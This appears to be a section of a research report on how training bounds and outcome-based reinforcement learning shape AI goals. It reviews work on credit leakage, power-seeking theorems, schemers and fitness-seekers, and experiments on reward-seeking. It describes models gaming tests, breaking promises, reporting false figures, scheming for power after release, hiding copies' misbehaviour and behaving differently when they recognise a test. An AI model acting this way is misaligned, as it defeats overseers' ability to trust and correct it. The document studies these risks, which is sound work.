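"Bounded" can refer to three limits. A *task bound* is a condition that marks the task as finished, such as a faulty program passing its tests. A *resource bound* limits the time, computing power, money and access that the system can use. A *credit bound* limits the period over which results count towards the model's training.

A system can have any of these without the others. Minsky's chess player has a task bound but no resource bound. A customer-service model might get two seconds and one reply per question, while its developers reward it if the customer still subscribes a year later. Its task and resources are tiny, but training can still teach it any habit that keeps people subscribing, including vagueness about how to cancel. Drexler mentions a milder real case, the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included making conversations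 as long as possible.

### How far credit reaches

Reinforcement learning states the credit bound in its definition of the return, which is the total reward that an action gets credit for. For an action at step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$, the return is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The sum stops at $T$. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) applies the same idea to a word game between two players, both controlled by one language model. A player's total reward is the sum over the turns of one game, and every game ends after a fixed maximum number of turns.

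If System C, the coding agent, writes a script that would help with its next project, any reward for that help appears only in the next episode's return. That return adjusts only the tokens C wrote in the next episode, so C gets no credit for writing the script. Outcome-based training assigns credit across a whole episode but not past its end, so the formal bound still holds.

How much protection this gives depends on the length of the episode. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 point per step by working at once, or spend its first eight steps getting access to a second computer, earning nothing, and then earn 2 points per step. Without discounting, preparing first earns $2(T-8)$ points in an episode of $T$ steps and working at once earns $T$, so preparing first earns more in any episode longer than 16 steps. The last column of the table gives the longest preparation that would still be worthwhile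 if it doubled the rate of work.

| Steps in episode | Discount factor | Weight at step 1 of a reward at the last step | Return from working at once | Return from preparing first | Longest preparation that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 steps |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 9.6 | 3.7 | 4 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | almost 0 | 100 | 185 | 68 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.37 | 6,321 | 12,627 | about 3,800 steps |
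| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 19,984 | 4,999 steps |

In a 10-step episode, the agent should start work immediately, but in a 10,000-step episode it should prepare first under every discount factor in the table. Even small advantages are worth preparing for in the longer episode. Without discounting, a tool that speeds up the work by 1% justifies up to 99 steps of preparation there, but not even one step in the 10-step episode.

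A discount factor of 0.99 considerably shortens an agent's time horizon, because a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. But it is of little use for training a reasoning model that is scored only at the end of each attempt. Discounting by 0.99 per token would reduce the first token's credit in a 3,000-token attempt to about a ten-trillionth of the score, so the model would learn almost nothing about how to begin. The basic update rule for outcome-based reinforcement learning has no discount, so only the length of the episode limits how far credit extends.

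A penalty for using resources can discourage preparation more than a time limit does. If renting the second computer deducts 1 point per step, the deduction cancels the extra output, and preparation brings no net gain however long the task lasts. A single deduction of 500 points only moves the break-even point from 16 steps to 516. This supports Drexler's insistence on accounting for resource use, provided that the penalty continues for as long as the benefit does.

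### Credit that leaks between episodes

The formal bound assumes that each episode starts afresh. Suppose the developers don't wipe C's sandbox between episodes, and C can leave notes in a folder. Finding and using old notes raises C's score in the current episode, so training rewards it. Training doesn't reward writing notes for a later episode, but C may learn to do it anyway. In a very long episode, the transcript can exceed what C can read at once, and then training rewards C for writing notes to itself. That habit could easily carry over to a folder that survives the episode, although this is a guess about how the training would generalise.

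Credit itself can also cross the boundary. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a very small test for this. They call it a unit test, after the short programs that software engineers use to check one function at a time. In the test, a system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past and future self. Its reward at each step depends on what it does now and on what it did one step earlier:

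| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the last step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected at the last step | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so a system that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so training credits each action only for its immediate reward. A system trained this way should defect. If it mostly cooperates, something in its training has credited its actions for later rewards.

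Ordinary policy-gradient training, the family that includes the update rule for reasoning models, almost always passed. Failures came from adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, it often produced cooperators. Each learner's own updates still pushed it towards defection, but a learner that happened to cooperate for a while collected higher rewards than its rivals, and the procedure copied it. This happened even when the procedure compared learners after every step, because a learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it tends to be in the better row of the table.

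Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed even without a population. In three of five runs, the system kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The estimates mix up an action's effect with the effect of the situation in which the system usually takes it. A steady cooperator mostly gets a reward of 0 for cooperating, while a steady defector mostly gets −1/2 for defecting, so cooperation can look as good as defection even though defecting is better at any given moment.

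So a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system. For language models, the population result matters more, because developers routinely train several versions and keep the best. If each version has its own persistent environment and developers compare total scores, they select for versions that invest in the environment, even though no individual update rewards doing so. Krueger and colleagues found that rotating the learners through different copies of the environment mostly solves the problem in the unit test, since the benefit of cooperating then goes to a rival. It worked less well in small populations whose learners were compared at every step, where they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

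The rotation didn't help in a more realistic experiment. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site in which reading about a topic makes a user more interested in it, and users return more often when the top article suits them. They scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Only recommenders that were more than 60% accurate caused this extra change. At lower accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so testing a weak system might not reveal the problem.

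Repeated retraining can have a similar effect without an obviously shared environment. Suppose an assistant has 100 users, half of whom approve of 90% of its answers and half of whom approve of 50%. The average is 70%. If a new version drives away 40 of the users who are hard to please, the average rises to 83%, although no answer has improved. A developer who picks the version with the highest approval will keep the new one and then train the next version on ratings from the remaining users.

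### Running the test on language models

The unit test evaluates a training procedure and is harder to use on a finished language model. One proposal is to describe the game in a prompt and see what the model does, but the result would be hard to interpret. A base model that cooperates with its future self may just be continuing the text as a sensible person would, since most people see why they should not cheat themselves.

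A more informative version would fine-tune the model on the game with reinforcement learning that rewards it only for the current step. If the model still persistently cooperated, its concern for later reward would probably have come from earlier training, and the proposal recommends extreme caution with such a model, including not releasing it. Even then, it would be hard to rule out that the model was imitating its training text. Because the game is simple and the paper is well known, a capable model could also recognise the test and behave accordingly. Putting the game in an invented language unlike anything in the training text might reduce both problems.

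### A loop around a model without memory

The bounds on tasks and resources were already loose under pretraining. A base model keeps nothing between calls, and each call ends after some number of tokens. But a short program can keep the memory in a file. It prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step, adds the result to the file and calls the model again with the file as its prompt. Each call is still bounded, but the loop runs until somebody stops it. Drexler lists separating memory from task performance among the ways to control AI systems, since an operator can then decide what a system remembers. The same separation lets an operator who wants long runs supply as much memory as the job needs.

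Such loops achieved little with early models because small errors at each step compounded over a long run. Outcome-based training on long tasks makes existing loops useful by making each step more reliable, without removing any formal limit.

The quality of the memory matters as well. OpenAI reports that two API settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Both settings change what the software around the model carries forward. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other compacts a long history into a shorter one.

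### How long the runs have become

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that agents can manage, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Human experts first do each task to establish how long it takes a person. METR then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures to find its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put this horizon at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would take about 22 months to get from 110 minutes to 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

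The horizon measures the tasks an agent can finish by how long they take people, not by how long the agent is allowed to run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a comparable figure for the company's own work, estimating that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, without help. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that success varied widely by task, with agents succeeding at 79% of the checks on training runs but failing 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day, so the resource limit on one person's agents can already be very high.

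The largest run in the public record settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at once, which reached a solution 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have done about a century of single-agent work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. A related problem about fluids without viscosity had taken nearly 100 agents about 50 hours.

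The run still had every kind of bound that a user can set. The task was a precise mathematical statement, and a proof checker could confirm when the agents had finished. People at OpenAI chose the problems and assigned some groups of agents to prove the statement and others to disprove it. They moved agents over from other problems once this one looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups. Partway through, they also replaced the model with a further-trained version, and the project continued because its progress was kept in messages and intermediate results.

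### A larger bound and no bound

A personal agent that runs continuously to look after somebody's email has no task bound, because no state of the inbox counts as finished. It still has a resource bound, set by its spending limit and the accounts it can use. Its credit bound depends on how its developer trained it. If the developer trained it on hour-long episodes, no update credited it for what happened the next day, although it may now run for months. If the developer later rewards it for whether users renew their subscriptions, the credit bound extends to the renewal date, and the product may look the same to its users.

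The limits also differ in who sets them. Whoever requests the work sets the task, and whoever pays for the computers usually sets the resource limit. The developer alone decides how long episodes last, whether environments start clean and how to choose between versions. A customer can see a spending limit in a contract but can't see the credit bound. Some researchers would shorten that bound to a single step by scoring each action on whether an overseer approves of it.

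A resource limit also holds only if the system can't change it. If System C can create new cloud computers on its customer's account, it could ignore an instruction to use only one, but it couldn't exceed a cap that the cloud provider enforces. Enforcement matters more in longer runs because, as the table shows, that is when extra computers become worth getting.

Training that stops at 10,000 steps gives no credit for anything at step 10,001. But Drexler's argument also needs tasks so short, or resources so hard to get, that gathering more resources wastes effort. In the example with the second computer, that condition fails after 16 steps. If episodes are long enough, an agent can learn to prepare, save its work and collect useful access, just as it could with no limit. Whether it keeps doing so beyond the episode length it trained on depends on what goals, if any, the training gave it.

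## Goals about the state of the world: what each kind of training selects for

The fifth premise is that training did not dispose the system to choose outputs because they bring about a particular state of the world. Three of the five plans rely on it completely. It is also the hardest premise to check, because a developer can read a network setting or a time limit but has to infer a goal from what the system does.

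### Four kinds of goal

The premise is about why a system acts as it does, and the same action can have different explanations. Suppose System C, the coding agent, repairs a fault in a payroll program. C may have a goal about the state of the world and make the repair because it leaves the program working. It may have a goal about its own text and write the kind of patch that usually completes such a transcript. It may have a goal about its score and make the repair because that scores well. Or it may be portraying a character, such as a conscientious engineer, who would repair the fault.

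These explanations can predict different behavior when the situation changes. If a colleague has already repaired the program, a system that aims at a working program has nothing left to do. A system that aims at a typical patch still writes a patch, and a system that aims at a high score does whatever the scoring program rewards, even if that breaks something. A conscientious engineer would report that the fault was gone, but a character afraid of looking idle might invent some work.

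Strictly speaking, a score is also a state of the world, since it is a number in a computer. A goal about the score is harmless while the system can raise it only by doing the task well. If the system can also raise the score by changing other things, its goal covers those things too.

Researchers disagree about whether any test can settle what a system's goal is. Some attribute goals to a system whenever that helps predict its behaviour, while others look for goals as distinct states inside the model. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Loose definitions also make goals easy to find. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines motivations broadly enough to include a tendency to close every bracket.

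A goal makes a system dangerous only in combination with other properties. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out that a language model might be able to plan without its plans determining what it writes. To seek power, a system must act on its plans and care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful.

### Characters learned in pretraining

Pretraining already teaches a model to represent the goals of characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) quotes a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, the model had to represent what each of them knew and wanted. David's goal of getting the job is a goal about the state of the world, but on janus's view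 in *Simulators* it belongs only to the character.

The distinction between simulator and character matters less when the model's text affects the world. If a program sends every email the model writes, David's reference reaches a real employer, and Linda loses the job whether the aim was David's or the model's. A base model may therefore satisfy the fifth premise even if a system built around it behaves as though it had a goal.

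Marks and colleagues argue that later training mostly works with these same characters. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and further training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

This helps explain why models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A person who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. When researchers trained on the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, because following that instruction is not evidence of bad character.

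The same reasoning applies to System C. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that the engineer it portrays is conscientious and a 10% chance that the engineer cuts corners. A conscientious engineer would rewrite the tests to get a pass 1% of the time, and a corner-cutter 40% of the time. If training treated one rewarded rewrite as evidence of which engineer it was, the chance of a corner-cutter would rise to $0.04/(0.04+0.009)$, or about 82%. Real updates are much smaller and don't follow this rule exactly, but repeated rewards could push in the same direction. C would then have a trait that might show up in tasks without tests.

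The character a model plays can also bring in goals that no reward favoured. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model went on to describe a goal of making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training rewarded this goal, which is a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. An argument based only on rewards would therefore leave out one source of goals.

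No one yet knows how much of an AI system's behaviour comes from the Assistant character. On what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the model only runs the simulation, and all the goals belong to the Assistant. On the opposite "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism chooses between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch characters whenever a user lost interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

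In one experiment, researchers wrote a user's message announcing a coin flip, in which heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two about equal probability. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence decides between the views, but the result suggests that a preference acquired in later training can affect text that another person is supposed to be writing.

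Marks and colleagues give a plausible reason to expect characters to remain important, because reusing an existing ability to simulate people is an easy way for a network to do what later training rewards. But reinforcement learning has also produced goal-directed play in chess and Go in networks that started with random parameters and had no characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect much larger amounts of later training to provide more opportunities for goal-directed behavior to develop without characters. They saw no obvious weakening of the persona model during 2025, when developers greatly expanded such training.

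### Reward on answers and reward on states

The persona model describes what training has to work with. What training favours also depends on what the system can change to raise its score, and causal influence diagrams make this precise. Such a diagram uses arrows to show how a system's decision, the things around it and its score affect one another. A system can gain by controlling something only if a path of arrows runs from that thing to the score, as *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains, and the system's decision also has to be able to affect it. The complete path is

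$$\text{decision} \;\rightarrow\; X \;\rightarrow\; \text{score}$$

where $X$ is whatever the system might control. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) restricts incentives to control in the same way, so that they predict behaviour. Without the restriction, a forecaster would have an "incentive" to change last year's weather.

| System | The score depends on | The output can change, during training | Training can reward control of |
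|---|---|---|---|
| A, maths reasoner | Final number and answer key | Its reasoning and final number | Its own text |
| B, forecaster | Forecast and recorded event | Its reasoning and forecast | Its own text |
| C, coding agent | Files in the sandbox | Its text, the files and anything else its commands reach | Its own text and the state of the sandbox |

A's text doesn't affect the answer key it is scored against, and B's forecasts don't affect the events they are scored against. Rewarding their answers therefore doesn't select for steering the world. C's commands change the files that determine its score, so training directly rewards C for bringing about a particular state in a very small part of the world.

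*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a system much like System B, a model with 14 billion parameters trained with the same scoring rule. The penalty for a missing forecast was 1 or 0.25, depending on the version. With the 0.25 penalty, a missing forecast scores the same as a forecast of 50%, so a model with a goal about its score would have no reason to prefer an honest "I can't tell" to saying nothing. Exploiting this flaw in the score still changes only the model's text.

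Giving a forecaster tools doesn't necessarily change this. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster that could search the web, read pages and look up financial data. They used more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket that already had answers, and filtered out information published after each question's cutoff date so the model couldn't look up the result. Searching affected the information the model had, but not the events it was forecasting. The trained model finished narrowly ahead of the four stronger commercial models in the comparison, at about 5% of the inference cost, so a developer can get competitive forecasts without rewarding any change to the world.

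Training on live questions comes closer to the boundary. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training environment that rewards forecasts of real events once the results are known, and reports that accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved over eight days of training. As long as nobody who could affect the events acts on a forecast, the diagram has the same arrows as B's.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities but different incentives, so a developer has to draw arrows that match the real causes to get the incentives right. Observing ordinary runs isn't enough to find those causes. For example, if C's sandbox also contains the scoring program, C may be able to raise its score without touching the faulty software, even if no attempt has yet done so.

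As with pretraining, the lack of an incentive doesn't rule a goal out. If A had acquired a goal about the world and solved its problems just as well, it would get the same score against the answer key.

### Planning backward from an answer

Rewarding correct answers can also teach habits that are useful for pursuing goals. Suppose A has to find the last three digits of a very large sum. One good approach is to work backwards. The last three digits are given by the remainder after division by 1,000, which A can find from the remainders after division by 8 and by 125, so it calculates those first. If such solutions succeed more often, outcome training teaches A to work backwards from the result it needs to the steps that would produce it, then carry them out.

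This procedure isn't specific to numbers. C does the same when it works out which function has to change before a test can pass. If somebody gave A a terminal and asked it to make a program work, the request would supply the goal and A's training would supply much of the method. This is probably the most important way in which a reward on answers weakens the fifth premise, because a system that readily adopts whatever goal the prompt contains can pursue a goal without having a standing one trained into it.

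Whether A would also plan towards results nobody requested is a separate question. Its training rewarded plans that ended in a correct number on the page, and plans about files or people go well beyond that. But training didn't teach A to treat the two kinds of plan differently either.

### The argument that outcome training produces consequentialists

In this debate, a consequentialist is a system that chooses actions for their expected results. Some researchers argue that longer and more varied reinforcement learning will produce consequentialists even if developers don't intend to. The argument has six steps:

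1. Pretraining treats the earlier text as fixed, so it gives a model no credit for the effects of its output.
2. Reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything it did to raise the final score, including changes to the environment.
3. In longer episodes, more of an action's value comes from what it makes possible later.
4. If the tasks vary enough, a habit that suits one of them is of little use in the others, but working out which result earns reward and how to bring it about helps in all of them.
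5. As developers spend a larger share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, this general procedure replaces imitation as the main influence on behaviour.
6. Almost any result is easier to bring about with more resources and less interference, so a system that works this way will tend to seek power.

The first two steps follow from how the two kinds of training work. The third holds whenever preparing first leads to a better result, as it does for an agent that can use eight steps to get a second computer. The fourth is plausible because a mixed set of tasks rewards general methods more often than narrow ones, but a network could also learn many separate habits. Most of the disagreement is about the last two steps.

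A related argument, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, is that a system capable of original research must choose actions for their results, because it will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. If so, limiting reinforcement learning wouldn't help, because any method that produced the ability would also produce this goal-directedness. Critics reply that a system can be able to pursue different goals in different contexts without having one that it pursues everywhere. That seems right about current systems. Defenders of the argument respond that inconsistent goals interfere with each other over a long project, so a system that notices the conflict has a reason to resolve it. It is unclear how strong that pressure would be.

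### Reward is not automatically the target

One reply to the argument is that reward only scales the change the update rule makes to the parameters, so the model doesn't have to represent reward or aim at it for the rule to work. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training probably strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. The robot could later learn that pressing a button delivers the reward and still have no inclination to press it.

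Selecting for an outcome doesn't necessarily produce a system that aims at that outcome. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people care about food, friends and their children, and many use contraception. Reward selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanied it in training. If the only red object in a maze is the exit, rewarding an agent for reaching the exit also rewards it for reaching red objects.

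This refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. It is a weaker objection to the six steps, because a system that aims for clean floors or passing tests is still a consequentialist. It also applies less to language models than to a robot that starts with no knowledge, because a language model's pretraining data includes text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. If some of the model's early reasoning is about what the grader wants, and that reasoning leads to high scores, training will strengthen it.

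### Whether pretraining holds the goals in place

Another reply is that pretraining comes first and has more influence. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model can already portray decent people who solve problems, and being decent rarely makes anyone worse at mathematics. Outcome training on System A's problems therefore does little to select against that character. Some who accept the six steps also accept this, and expect that a model can undergo a fair amount of reinforcement learning before it becomes dangerous.

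The protection is weaker where decent behavior earns less reward than cheating, as it does for C whenever the tests can be fooled. The protection also depends on how much reinforcement learning developers do, and they have a commercial reason to do more because customers want agents that finish long jobs. A company that held back might lose its lead to a competitor that did more.

### What power-seeking theorems prove

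The last step relies on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together. *Goal realization* is the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that many intelligent agents would try to get power. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that they would seek it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, money would help most people with their goals, and most people try to earn some, but very few rob banks to get it.

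Thorstad examines two mathematical results. One comes from a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of a universe. Suppose two regions each contain ten useful bits and ten spent ones, and the agent values a useful bit at 1 in the region where people live and at 3 in the other. It can destroy a useful bit to get the energy to restore a spent one elsewhere. Destroying all ten useful bits in the human region to restore the ten spent ones in the other raises the total value from 40 to 60. If the values were reversed, the agent would strip the other region to improve the human one.

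Thorstad objects that the danger in this model depends on the weights, which the designers could set, and that nothing in the theorem shows they would set them badly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the agent remakes the human region whatever its weight, and that human preferences are too complicated for the result to suit people. Thorstad considers this claim important but unsupported by the theorem.

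The other result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns agents that keep their options open. Suppose that shutting down leads to one final state, while staying on gives a choice of nine others. If ten different rewards are assigned to these states at random, there is a 90% chance that the agent must stay on to reach the best one. The calculation is sound, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Thorstad also notes that avoiding shutdown is a long way from taking control of humanity, and that a system clever enough to do that might understand why it would be wrong. In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends the criticism to the leading defences of instrumental convergence and finds none strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking.

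These objections show gaps in the case for catastrophe, but they don't show that catastrophe is unlikely. Carlsmith's treatment of incentives explains why. Suppose an employee could steal $10 million from her company's payment system and go on the run. She values her present life at 40, the money at 100, the lying and theft at −30, and getting caught at −60. With an even chance of success, stealing is worth $0.5\times70-0.5\times60=5$, less than the 40 she already has, so she stays honest. With a 95% chance, it is worth 63.5, so she steals, even though her motives haven't changed.

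An AI system with ordinary scruples and a mild interest in resources could behave well while it was weak and badly once it was strong. Carlsmith argues that if taking power were very easy, the system could probably also find a way to do it that its scruples didn't rule out. Limits on what a system can do are therefore worth keeping even when its motives seem acceptable.

### Fitness-seekers, schemers and mixtures

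Even if outcome training produces goals, the reward doesn't determine which ones. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats motives as competing for influence over a model's actions. A motive is "fit" to the extent that it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 projects in C's training have sound tests, and the other five have faulty tests that pass only if the result is wrong. With a motive to repair the software properly, C would earn an average reward of 0.95. With a motive to make the tests pass by any means, it would earn 1, so training favours the second motive. If the developers corrected the faulty tests, C would earn the same reward with either motive.

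The essay identifies three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum. A *fitness-seeker* aims at reward, or at something else closely tied to the model being selected. A *schemer* has some long-term goal of its own and scores well in training because doing so will let it influence events after release. A *mixture*, which the essay calls a kludge, has many narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that together earn a high score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the first kind further. One fitness-seeker might aim at reward in the current episode, and another at being the system that developers release, even if that means getting less reward.

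All of them can behave identically in training. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" that might distinguish some of them. In this test, developers truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| Main motive | Response to an honest test | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the episode | Takes the reward | Probably acts as if someone might still be scoring it |
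| Being released and used | Refuses, to avoid replacement | Works to stay in use, and might take power if it safely could |
| A long-term goal of its own | Refuses, to avoid replacement | Seeks lasting power when it has a good opportunity |
| Mixture of narrow motives | Depends on the mixture | May closely resemble its behaviour in training |

The test works only if the model believes the offer. Redwood Research also expects a reward-seeker to be a fairly reliable monitor of other copies of itself, because it would gain nothing by hiding their misbehaviour. A system that aimed to stay in use might keep quiet if a report could get the whole model withdrawn. The danger from a reward-seeker depends heavily on what it treats as an episode. It could hardly take over anything before one short task is scored, but it might if it treated its entire period of use as one episode.

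Which motive training produces depends on things other than the score. A schemer has to carry an extra piece of reasoning, that it should seek reward only as long as reward serves its real goal. Training never exercises that condition, so the extra reasoning might fade and leave a fitness-seeker. But many long-term goals would lead to scheming, so there are more ways to end up with a schemer. As one reader of the essay objected, that counting argument is weak without an account of which goals a network learns easily. Mixtures of motives are quick to use because they need little reasoning, but they cope badly with unfamiliar tasks, so more varied training should favour the other two. Pretraining matters too. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, and training can't strengthen a cheat that the model never tries.

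Real systems are unlikely to have a single motive. A reward-seeker with a slight interest in long-term power would still accept the offer in an honest test, but it might undermine its developers in small ways that don't reduce its reward. Trying to train away visible reward-seeking could make matters worse, because a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes every test also selects for motives that are hard to detect, such as the wish to be released. Redwood Research thinks competition would make this hard to avoid, since the alternatives are to release a model with known problems or to fall behind.

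Systems A and B could also end up as fitness-seekers, although their training would reward only textual ways of getting a high score. If A's main motive were to get answers marked correct, and somebody later gave it access to the computer holding the answer key, reading the key would serve that motive just as well as solving the problem would. If A were instead driven by a mixture of mathematical habits, it would have much less reason to read the key.

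The account also leaves out changes after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that reflection might be the dominant cause of an AI system's motives. A system that keeps notes, exchanges messages with its copies and thinks about its own aims could change those aims without any parameter update. Short-term goals may be less likely to survive this process, since a system that cares only about its current score has little reason to preserve that goal for next month.

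## Experiments on whether outcome training produces goals

A model that aims for a high score and a model that aims to do the job properly behave alike whenever the scoring is sound. To tell them apart, researchers have changed what a model believes about its scoring, tracked particular behaviors over a training run, and trained models to cheat and then looked for misconduct in other situations. Nearly all of these experiments use programming tasks, so they provide evidence mostly about System C, the coding agent, and almost none about System B, the forecaster.

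Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward hacking as taking actions that score well but that the designers didn't intend, and reward-seeking as reasoning about what would score well and then acting on it. Only reward-seeking involves a goal about the score. A simple program that steers a boat in a video game can reward hack by finding an unintended way to pile up points, without having any concept of a reward. A coding model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it considers faking the tests, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and then does honest work.

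### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI ran the most direct experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changed its behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on about 9,000 invented documents, such as memos, style guides and news articles. Half described OpenAI's automatic code grader as preferring one way of writing programs, and half described another authority, such as users, as preferring the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies coding tasks. A model that aims for a high score should write in the style it believes the grader prefers, and one that aims to please users should write in the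 style it believes they prefer.

The style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, had no right answer. The documents described only what the authorities liked and never how AI models behave, because a model might simply imitate a description of AI behavior. Putting the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may treat a stated conflict between grader and user as a test. GPT-5.5 did so and submitted the code the user would have wanted.

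Documents about the grader alone would also have given misleading results. A model might infer that users like whatever the grader likes, and adopt the style for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore always set two authorities against each other and measured the gap

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

where $R_1$ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the other authority doesn't, and $R_2$ is how often it uses the style when the preferences are swapped. The logarithms keep the measure from flattening out when a model already uses a style nearly always or nearly never.

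To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it means the method can miss a weak preference for users.

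They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, covering every pair of four authorities, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later checkpoints sided increasingly with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed much less. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, all of the gaps should have grown. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python problems and less consistent on more realistic programming exercises.

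The same method worked on honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise and the results of applying the formula above to those rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
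|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. The change was larger in the other direction. Once the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, although the same documents said leadership wanted the task finished. Its good behaviour seems to have depended on what it believed the grader rewarded as much as its bad behaviour did. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model can succeed only by reporting false figures to a regulator.

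Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on software tests. For one of the styles, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned. At least in gpt-oss-120b, training on particular cheats produced a wider sensitivity to what the grader rewards.

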